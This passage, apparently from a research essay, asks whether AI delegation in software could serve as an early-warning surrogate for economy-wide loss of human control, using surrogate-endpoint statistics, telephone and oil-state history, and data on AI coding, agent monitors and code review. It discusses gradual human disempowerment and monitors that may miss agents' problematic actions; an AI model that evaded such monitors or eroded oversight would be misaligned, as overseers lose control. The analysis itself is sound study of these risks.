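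In the example, careful firms form one stratum because they review with or without the rule, and careless firms form another because they review only under the rule. The rule has no effect on control in the careful stratum and adds 20 points in the careless one. A good surrogate should show this pattern, which *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding surrogates by this method, describes as little or no effect on the outcome where the treatment leaves S unchanged, and some effect where it changes S. Frangakis and Rubin made the first half a requirement, called causal necessity, that the treatment can affect T only where it affects S. The undo system would violate this requirement, since careful firms would gain 10 points without any change in their reviewing.

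Nobody can observe both values for the same firm. Once the rule is in force, every firm reviews, and nobody can tell which ones would have done so anyway. At a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to basing conclusions on such groups. The panel's example was the effect of an HIV vaccine on the amount of virus in people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. He pointed out that nobody knows who those people are, or who they will be in the next population. Another panellist, Devan Mehrotra, defended the method and said that his team had planned the main analysis of a landmark trial around it.

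The method also works for policies. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* illustrates this with a revision of US air-quality standards that required counties with too much fine-particle pollution to draw up plans to reduce it. A county's status under the rule is Z, the change in pollution is S and the change in mortality is T. The strata separate the counties whose pollution fell because of the rule from the others. If the rule also reduced mortality in counties where it left pollution unchanged, it must have done so in some other way. A study of delegation could follow this design with firms or regions in place of counties, if it had a way to measure control in place of mortality.

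### Causal effects and causal association

Weir and Taylor use a distinction drawn by the statisticians Joffe and Greene to sort the methods into two families. Methods based on causal effects, which include Prentice's criteria, combine the effect of the treatment (Z) on the surrogate (S) with the effect of S on the true outcome (T) to infer the effect of Z on T. Methods based on causal association assess whether the effect of Z on S predicts its effect on T, without having to assume that S causes T. This second family includes principal stratification and the trial-level R², which measures how well effects on S predict effects on T across many trials.

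Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain that the first family has to assume that S could be set separately from the treatment, while the second has to assume only that Z could be set. I think this counts heavily against using the first family for delegation. A government can alter the share of changes that people approve only through a particular means, such as a law, a subsidy or a new design, each with its own side effects. "The effect of S on T" may therefore have no single value to estimate.

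A sector signal has a further difficulty, because most policies that matter for the whole economy also act outside the sector. If a law required human approval of AI decisions in software firms, banks and hospitals, its effect on human control in hospitals would not pass through software firms. The independence criterion could then hold only if the software signal recorded the law's effect so fully that the hospitals added no further information, which is very unlikely. A software signal would therefore probably fail Prentice's test for any economy-wide policy.

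Such a signal can still be useful. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) discusses a close parallel. Doctors can look at the retina far more easily than at the brain, and in diseases such as cerebral malaria the two may suffer similar damage. Nobody supposes that the disease reaches the brain through the retina, but the retina could still be informative if the same process affects both tissues in the same way. MacCormick and colleagues stress that a surrogate need not lie on the causal path. Software might be informative about banks and hospitals for the same reason. That would depend on whether policies that change delegation in software also change human control elsewhere by a predictable amount, and testing this would take more than one policy.

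### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can happen even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria. They considered statistical surrogates, which satisfy Prentice's independence criterion; principal surrogates, which satisfy causal necessity; and strong surrogates, where the treatment Z affects the endpoint T only through the surrogate S. For all three, knowing that Z raises S and S raises T is not enough to tell whether Z raises or lowers T.

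The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise: a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, confounding, and effects that do not carry through from the treatment to the outcome.

**A direct effect.** Suppose the treatment changes S by a, each unit of S changes T by b, and the treatment also changes T by c without going through S. If these effects are additive, the total effect on T is a × b + c. This total can be negative even when a and b are both positive, if c is negative and larger in magnitude than a × b. For example, suppose a rule raises the share of human-approved software changes by 20 percentage points, and each point adds 0.1 to control, for a gain of 2. But firms free people for the reviews by handing customer complaints to an AI system, and this lowers control by 3. Control then falls by 1 overall while the signal improves. This route violates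 Prentice's independence criterion, so a large enough study could detect it, unless a hidden common cause concealed it as in the example of the undo system.

**Confounding** may be the only reason S and T go together: something else raises both. Suppose careful firms fill in a sign-off form for every change, and careless firms fill in none. The forms take time away from testing, which lowers a firm's control score by 10 points. Careful firms still score 70, against 40 for careless firms, so anyone comparing firms would conclude that forms go with better control. Then a law makes the forms compulsory. Careful firms stay at 70 and careless firms drop to 30, so the average falls from 55 to 50 even though every firm now has a perfect score on the signal.

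**Effects that do not carry through.** The treatment improves S in some cases, but S makes a large difference to T in other cases. This is the least intuitive route because it needs neither a side effect nor a hidden cause. Let S be the depth of review, meaning the number of people who check an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Human control over the decision is 0 with no reviewer, 8 with one and 10 with two, so each added reviewer increases control.

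At first, every case gets one reviewer. Then a new rule requires two reviewers for any case that gets reviewed. The firm hires more reviewers but not enough, so 60% of cases get two reviewers and 40% get none.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Mean depth | Mean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control at this depth | 0 | 8 | 10 | | |
| Cases before the rule | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 8 |
| Cases after the rule | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 | 6 |

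The firm does 20% more reviewing, which raises mean depth from 1.0 to 1.2. But mean control falls from 8 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because control rises by 2 points in the 60% of cases that gain a reviewer and falls by 8 in the 40% that lose their only reviewer.

The example satisfies all four of Prentice's criteria. The rule changes both the depth of review and human control, and depth predicts control. The example makes control depend only on depth, so control is independent of the rule given depth. Causal necessity also holds, since control would not change in a case whose depth stayed the same. The criteria fail to prevent the paradox because Prentice's definition concerns only whether the treatment affects T, not in which direction. A study that recorded the depth of every case would correctly conclude that the rule had changed human control, but it would get the direction wrong if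 it judged the change by average depth.

Mean depth is misleading here because it gives equal weight to the first and second reviewers, although the first adds more control. Mean depth is the share of cases with at least one reviewer plus the share with at least two, while mean control is 8 times the first share plus 2 times the second. The rule cut the first share from 100% to 60% and raised the second from 0% to 60%, so mean depth rose from 1 to 1.2 while mean control fell from 8 to 6. If each reviewer had added 5 points, mean control would have risen from 5 to 6, and mean depth would have been a sound guide.

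This suggests that looking at the whole distribution of the signal would close this particular route. *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) proposes criteria of this kind. In the example, if the share of cases with at least one reviewer and the share with at least two had both risen, mean control could not have fallen. A regulator who published the two shares separately would have seen the problem. If only the average were published, firms could even meet a target for more review by no longer reviewing a large share of their cases.

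Under stronger conditions, the direction of the effect on S is enough to infer the direction of the effect on T. Chen and colleagues, who worked out some of these conditions, call surrogates that meet them "consistent". *Sufficient conditions for concluding surrogacy based on observed data* (Wu, He and Geng, 2011) strengthens Prentice's criteria for the same purpose, with conditions that use data from earlier trials. MacCormick and colleagues point out that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that fails them may still be sound.

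VanderWeele's own safeguard is less formal. MacCormick and colleagues report that he turned the three routes into questions: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether a common cause might explain the association between S and T, and whether the treatment might affect S in different people from those in whom S affects T. Answering "probably not" to all three gives more reason to trust the surrogate.

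I doubt that anyone could give that answer for a sector signal today. A law that covers several sectors has effects outside the one that supplies the signal. Well-run firms probably both review more and keep more control, and rules about review tend to move a limited number of reviewers from some cases to others. These problems do not mean that a given policy would backfire. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, VanderWeele thought the most effective way to assess the risk was to compare many trials. Where those trials do not exist, as with delegation, the answers have to come from existing knowledge of how the policy, the signal and human control are connected.

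## Arguments from mechanism and tests from history

A plausible mechanism for a sector signal needs several steps. AI systems take over decisions in software, and then in other sectors. People earn a smaller share of income. Firms and governments depend less on people as workers, customers and taxpayers, so they respond less to what people want. The whole chain is less likely than any single step. If each of the four steps after software had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be only 41%.

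No country has gone through the whole process of delegation to AI, but we can partially test the arguments against historical cases. Machines have already taken over most of the work in a few sectors, and some governments get most of their revenue from oil instead of from taxing their citizens.

### What Kulveit and colleagues argue and what they assume

Kulveit and colleagues argue for every link, but each argument also depends on something they assume:

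| Link | Their argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation spreads | Firms that keep strict oversight lose to competitors, companies can copy AI systems cheaply, and regulation burdens human labour more than AI | AI systems become good enough at nearly all mental work |
| Labour's share of income falls | Employers buy AI labour in place of human labour | New kinds of work for people don't make up the loss |
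| Institutions depend less on people | Households have less to spend, states tax AI profits instead of wages, and AI systems do the work of police and officials | Governments manage to collect tax on AI profits |
| Human influence weakens | Strikes, boycotts and protests lose their force, and states have less reason to look after citizens | Institutions serve people fairly well today, largely because they need them |

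They describe the pressure to delegate as general and acting on each part of society separately, and do not claim that one sector will lead the others. Delegation in software would then indicate delegation in hospitals in the way the retina can indicate the state of the brain, because the same cause affects both. But if a government shielded only software firms from competition, delegation might fall there while the pressure on hospitals stayed the same, so the indicator would improve without hospitals becoming any safer.

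Kulveit and colleagues also describe two ways in which one sector could influence others directly. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to change laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People may also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to replace it, even if AI can't do the job yet. A student who sees programmers losing work might decide against training as an accountant, which would leave accountancy firms with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

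Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and giving people the money would not solve the problem, because people would rely on the state for their income just when the state stopped relying on them for its revenue.

The arithmetic of taxation supports part of this reply. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

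maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much labour income there is to tax. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of GDP, if labour earns 60% of income. If labour earns 10%, the maximum is under 10% of GDP, and a government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere. We can't infer from the formula whether it would then neglect its citizens.

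### Telephone operators

The early links are easier to test, because sectors have automated before. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies the replacement of American telephone operators. In 1920, most callers still needed an operator to connect them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women in the US had this job, as did about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, soon became the country's largest employer, and operators made up around half of its workforce.

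Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross used these sudden changes to measure the effects. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and in local newspapers, after reviewing more than 26,000 pages. They compared census records from 1910 to 1940 across 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They subtracted the change in cities that had not switched from the change in cities that had. Larger cities tended to switch first, so they adjusted for population and checked that employment had followed similar trends beforehand. Some of the timing was still close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched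 in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939.

After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. But young women who reached working age later were as likely to have jobs as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in food service. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

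The women who were already operators did worse. Many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, a switch had made operators about 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job. It had made those over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still working, it had made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely.

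So automation nearly eliminated a common job without reducing the employment of the next generation. The most likely reason is that employers found new uses for the workers it freed. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. But employment fell after the switch in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression. The link between automation and lost labour income therefore depended on the demand for workers elsewhere. Across the US economy, that demand has generally been strong enough to keep labour's share of GDP stable.

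Telephones also show how slowly automation can spread. Engineers had a working automatic system by the early 1890s, but according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, only about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910. Most were customers of small independent companies in small towns and rural areas. AT&T's companies had moved 32% of their telephones to dialling by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and they finished only in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), by the same two economists, explains that nearly every other activity at AT&T was tied to the operators' work, so the company had to adapt itself and the technology to each other before it could begin. An observer who took the rural companies of 1910 as a leading indicator would have correctly predicted that automation would spread, but could easily have been wrong by decades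 about when.

Feigenbaum and Gross measured jobs and pay, not human control, but their history suggests that people kept control. AT&T's regional managers decided when each exchange would automate, and the company still needed local regulators to approve its prices. The machines also took over very little judgement, since callers had always chosen whom to call.

The case exposes a weakness in one candidate intermediate endpoint, the time an organisation needs to restore human operation. A single exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible pairs of callers, and today's networks are far larger. No telephone company could go back to connecting every call by hand, so any company would fail a restoration drill completely. Yet hardly anyone would say that people have therefore lost control of the telephone network. A drill would need to test whether people could take back the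 decisions that matter, such as whom to serve and what to charge.

### Farming and share trading

Farming was a much larger case. About four in ten American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred do today. Machines took over most of the physical work, but for most of that time farmers still decided what to plant and when to sell, so this was mainly adoption, with little delegation. It shows that a sector can lose nearly all its workers without an economy-wide loss of control, but it is a weak test of what happens when machines make the decisions.

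Share trading is a better test, because computers choose what to buy and sell without a person approving each order. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part. Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for anyone to review the individual trades. But the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply.

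People lost control of the market for some minutes, then regained it by changing its rules. Delegating most decisions in a sector therefore need not mean losing control of it. But the people who changed the rules worked for exchanges and regulators, which had not handed those decisions to machines. If regulators had also delegated their work, the recovery might have been much harder. This is only one incident, but it is a reason to track delegation in the bodies that supervise a sector as well as in the sector itself.

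An early-warning system based only on the proportion of work done by machines would have given false alarms for telephone switching, farming and share trading. Machines came to do most of the work in each sector, but no general loss of human control followed.

These three cases offer much less reassurance about AI than they might seem to. If each sector were an independent test with a 63% chance of leading to a loss of control, we would still see no losses in any of the three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three good outcomes rule out very little. The cases are also familiar examples, not a random sample of the sectors that have automated.

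### States that live on oil

None of these sectors freed a government from its dependence on its citizens, so they leave the last link untested. Oil states come closer. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets much of its revenue from sources such as oil exports instead of from taxing its own people. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what AI might do. The harmful effect of resource wealth, known as the resource curse, is contested, though Irwin and colleagues treat it as established.

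*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the claim with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Most earlier work consisted of case studies from the Middle East, where nearly every government had been authoritarian since independence, so there was almost no variation to explain. Research on loss of human control has the same difficulty today. Ross measured a country's reliance on oil as the ratio of its fuel exports to its GDP, which in the mid-1990s was about 46% in Kuwait, 34% in Saudi Arabia and 13% in Norway. He concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic.

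Ross considered three explanations, and each has a possible counterpart for AI:

- **Low taxes and patronage.** Oil money lets a government tax lightly and spend generously, so people make fewer demands for accountability. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income might have the same effect.
- **Repression.** Oil money pays for internal security. AI systems could make security cheaper, and they could replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order.
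- **Missing social change.** Growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect states to have less reason to educate people whose work they no longer need.

The case studies that Ross reviews reach conflicting conclusions about taxation. One found that pressure for political representation in Jordan increased after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, and he saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand democracy.

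The main challenge came from a different way of analysing the data. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in a draft of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to examine whether countries became less democratic as their own dependence on resources grew. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. In the version published in 2011, they argued that lasting differences between countries could have produced the results they were challenging.

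An invented example shows how this can happen. The democracy scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Oil exports, earlier | Oil exports, later | Democracy, earlier | Democracy, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% of GDP | 40% of GDP | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 0% of GDP | 10% of GDP | 8 | 9 |

At either date, A's oil exports are 30 points higher than B's and its democracy score is 6 points lower. Comparing the two countries therefore gives a negative correlation, with 0.2 points less democracy for each extra point of oil exports. Within each country, however, the correlation is positive, because democracy rose by 1 point while oil exports rose by 10.

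Country A may have had weak courts and no parliament long before anyone found oil there. Those weak institutions could explain both its low democracy score and its reliance on oil, because few other industries would grow under them. Ross measured reliance as oil exports divided by the size of the economy, which makes this explanation more likely. Oil exports of $10 billion are 50% of a $20 billion economy but 5% of a $200 billion economy, so a country can look dependent on oil because the rest of its economy failed to develop.

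Haber and Menaldo dealt with this by including country fixed effects, which remove everything about a country that stays constant throughout the data. They also included year fixed effects, which remove changes that affect all countries at once. In the example, democracy may have risen in both countries because of a worldwide trend, in which case the rise would not be evidence about the effect of oil.

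Comparing countries only with themselves also has a drawback. If a country had plenty of oil and a dictator for the whole period, the method would attribute the dictatorship to the country's permanent character, even if oil money had kept the dictator in power.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. The abstract of the published version attributes the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s gained control of oil profits that had previously gone in large part to foreign companies. An average over two centuries would hide an effect that appeared only near the end.

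The relationship between oil and democracy may vary by place as well as time. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning on Latin America, where oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours. Dictatorships there were also more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

Ross later made a more specific claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he wrote that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. That claim does not imply that oil would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, and Norway has remained a democracy.

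The evidence is disputed, but oil has probably helped dictatorships survive in recent decades, at least in some regions, when the money reached the government. AI profits may not reach the government, because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, AI companies are multinationals and can move their profits to countries with low taxes. A government that failed to tax those profits could run short of money and become more dependent on its remaining taxpayers. Irwin and colleagues list both fiscal crises and rentier states among the risks of AI, but one government is unlikely to suffer fully from both at once. Anyone monitoring this link should therefore track how much of a government's revenue comes from AI profits, as well as labour's share of income.

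Even a strong resource curse would not amount to loss of human control. Most people in an oil dictatorship may have very little influence, but the rulers are people, and they rely on other people to staff the army and the ministries. Oil states provide evidence about how power shifts from many people to a few, but none has experienced the further shift of power from people to AI systems.

### Machines that replace tasks and machines that replace judgement

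Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from the machines in the reassuring parts of this history. Earlier machines either made people more productive or took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic. A calculator does the sum, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could become a better substitute for human thought across most of the economy.

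If so, the process that protected young women in the 1920s and 1930s might not work again. Mechanical switches could connect calls but not take dictation, so a woman who would have become an operator could become a secretary instead. If an AI system could do both jobs, an employer would have no reason to hire a person for either. The rescue of the stock market in 2010 might not be repeatable either, because it depended on people whose judgement no machine had replaced.

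Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising wages during the transition would therefore be equally consistent with their theory and with the view that nothing is wrong.

Feigenbaum and Gross are more confident that the past is a guide. They think the economic forces behind their results are general, and they note that the operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers are likely to today. More time would help people adapt. But they acknowledge that software, robots and AI could affect a much larger share of employment. Their evidence can't show what would happen if AI systems also competed for the replacement jobs.

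The reply also makes the theory harder to support, because if no earlier machine resembles AI in the relevant way, history cannot show that the chain holds any more than it can show that AI is safe. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen these institutions work without relying on people. The history still rules out a warning based only on how much of a sector machines have taken over, because that figure would look the same for a telephone switch as for a system that replaced human judgement everywhere.

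The two views make different predictions about new work. If AI resembles the telephone switch, people who would have done the automated jobs should start taking jobs in occupations that their local industries had not used before, as happened with secretarial work. If AI can replace most human judgement, employers should give many of the new tasks to AI systems from the start. Researchers could look for this difference in employment records long before anyone could observe a loss of human control.

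## What usage and employment records show about early sectors

Software companies keep detailed records of who does what. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", a proposal that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the product. The hosting platform logs the author, the reviewers and the dates. AI research is another candidate for an early sector, since much of it is writing and running software. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, now publishes figures on how much of this work Claude does.

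### Code and research inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, which lets Claude write, edit and run code. The 80% figure counts only code that reaches production, whereas the figure of 90% or more that the company's leaders had given publicly also included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim.

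Claude's share of the code measures adoption rather than delegation, because a person may still read and approve every line. It also doesn't show whether people write less code, since the share could be the same whether Claude replaced human work or added to it. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would still be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. But some of that remainder came from other automatic tools, and one employee had written no code for about five months, so people may well write less than they did.

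Estimates of productivity gains also vary. Anthropic believes the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, which the company suspects is also too high. Thomas Kwa, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that individual productivity more than doubled.

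In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting value as 1% in March.

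The index measures something between adoption and delegation. AL4 could include a supervisor who checks every result and still decides whether to accept it. It could also include one who reads only a final summary and may have delegated hundreds of smaller decisions.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages. If a newer model rated the same work more generously, the index would rise even if the work had not changed. People could check for this by rating a sample of tasks from both months without knowing the dates.

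Claude's share of work can also rise without people leading any less of it. Suppose people led 99 units of work in February and Claude led 1. If people still led 99 in August and Claude led 35, Claude's share would have risen from 1% to 26% (35 / 134). Some of Claude's work at Anthropic seems to be additional. In April 2026, it shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

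Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to measuring delegation. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. These counts could mean that the agents rarely do anything that needs a person's attention, or that the monitors miss it when they do.

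All these figures come from the company they describe, though outsiders have checked some of its other claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The mistake affected only one answer, but readers could not have spotted it from a published percentage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with it. The metrics they propose include capital's share of research spending. This would show a laboratory spending more on computers and less on staff, but like labour's share of GDP, it would not show who makes the decisions.

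### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic can also see how much freedom its customers give Claude. When it published Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) in February, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

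Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, delegation rose without an equal loss of control, and counting approvals alone would overstate that loss.

There are two reasons for caution. People who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start. Many interruptions are also not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users, who interrupted 9% of turns, had the same mix of reasons, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns.

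Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that Claude took within products built by other businesses. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But customers may also review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it. The same uncertainty affects Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), which reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude involved automation, often "full task delegation".

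Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. This figure comes closer than the others to measuring control, but it treats each action separately. A programmer can undo any one of a thousand edits and still be unable to rebuild the product without Claude.

Later data will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They turned down the other 3% or so, which is a version of the share of approvals that change a decision. The company says most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but it also thinks manual review can become a habit. It has now made auto mode, its alternative to manual review, the default on several plans. If the share of unsupervised sessions then jumps, much of the increase will be due to the company's decision, and a researcher who combined the two periods into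 one series would mistake it for a change in what users wanted.

### From code to releases

More AI-written code does not necessarily lead to much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the difference between code written and software finished, using public records on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and confidential Microsoft data on who used which AI tools.

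One study matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Using the previous year avoided comparisons with people who were also secretly using AI. The study also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and repeated the analysis on coding tools without AI.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The gap was widest for agents that work alongside developers, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the estimate for releases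 leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that people and AI output are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If human effort stays fixed, their formula becomes:

growth factor at the next stage = [θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

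Here A is the factor by which output at the earlier stage grows, and θ is how strongly the next stage depends on it, from 0 to 1. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling code output raises output at the next stage by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Code output could therefore keep rising for years after it had stopped being of much use as an indicator of releases.

If a firm also doubled the capacity of the human stage, perhaps by handing reviews to AI systems, output at the next stage would double too. A shrinking gap between code and releases might therefore be a better sign of delegation than the amount of code. It would still be ambiguous, since hiring more reviewers would also shrink the gap.

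The gains were smaller still in software use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for internal use, where the effects could be different.

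These are good measures of adoption and output, but none of them measures human control. They also show that an upstream measure can mislead badly. Someone who used commits as a surrogate for finished software would have expected about six times the increase in releases that the researchers found.

### Who reviews the extra code

Pull requests show delegation better, because they record who reviewed a change before it was merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target that, within twelve months, each engineer would merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The company did not limit engineers' use of AI tools.

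The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared changes in developers' monthly output with changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months, as Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in jobs in cities. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters had been far more productive before they adopted any AI.

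Output hardly changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, with gains probably larger than the industry average.

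By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled had doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's official measure of success was merged pull requests, which did not reflect any of these changes.

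This is the clearest record of delegation among these studies, but it is incomplete because a person may still read the automated comments and decide whether to merge. The shift to automated review did not visibly harm the product. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, but the figures could also have stayed flat because fewer people were looking closely enough to notice faults.

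Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. Both findings can be true if many changes get no review and the rest get longer reviews. Averaging only the reviewed changes would then make scrutiny appear to have increased.

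### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records cover far more of the economy than software logs do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use them to study young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. They describe an employment gap between these workers and their peers, but no widespread displacement.

Remote work is a competing explanation. Jobs that AI can help with are mostly screen work, so people can often do them from home. If managers find beginners hard to train at a distance, they may hire fewer of them for those jobs whether or not they use AI. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily people can do them remotely. If AI were responsible, the gap should also appear in jobs that people have to do in the office.

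Even if AI caused the gap, it would measure demand for labour, not delegation. An employer might hire fewer beginners because experienced staff now get through more work, while those staff still make every decision. The gap also does not show whether the people who were not hired found other work, as young women did after telephone exchanges were automated. To find out, researchers would have to follow those who were not hired into other occupations.

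### From a rising series to an association

The records differ in what they measure and in who produced them:

| Record | Producer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code | Anthropic | Adoption |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models | Adoption and some delegation |
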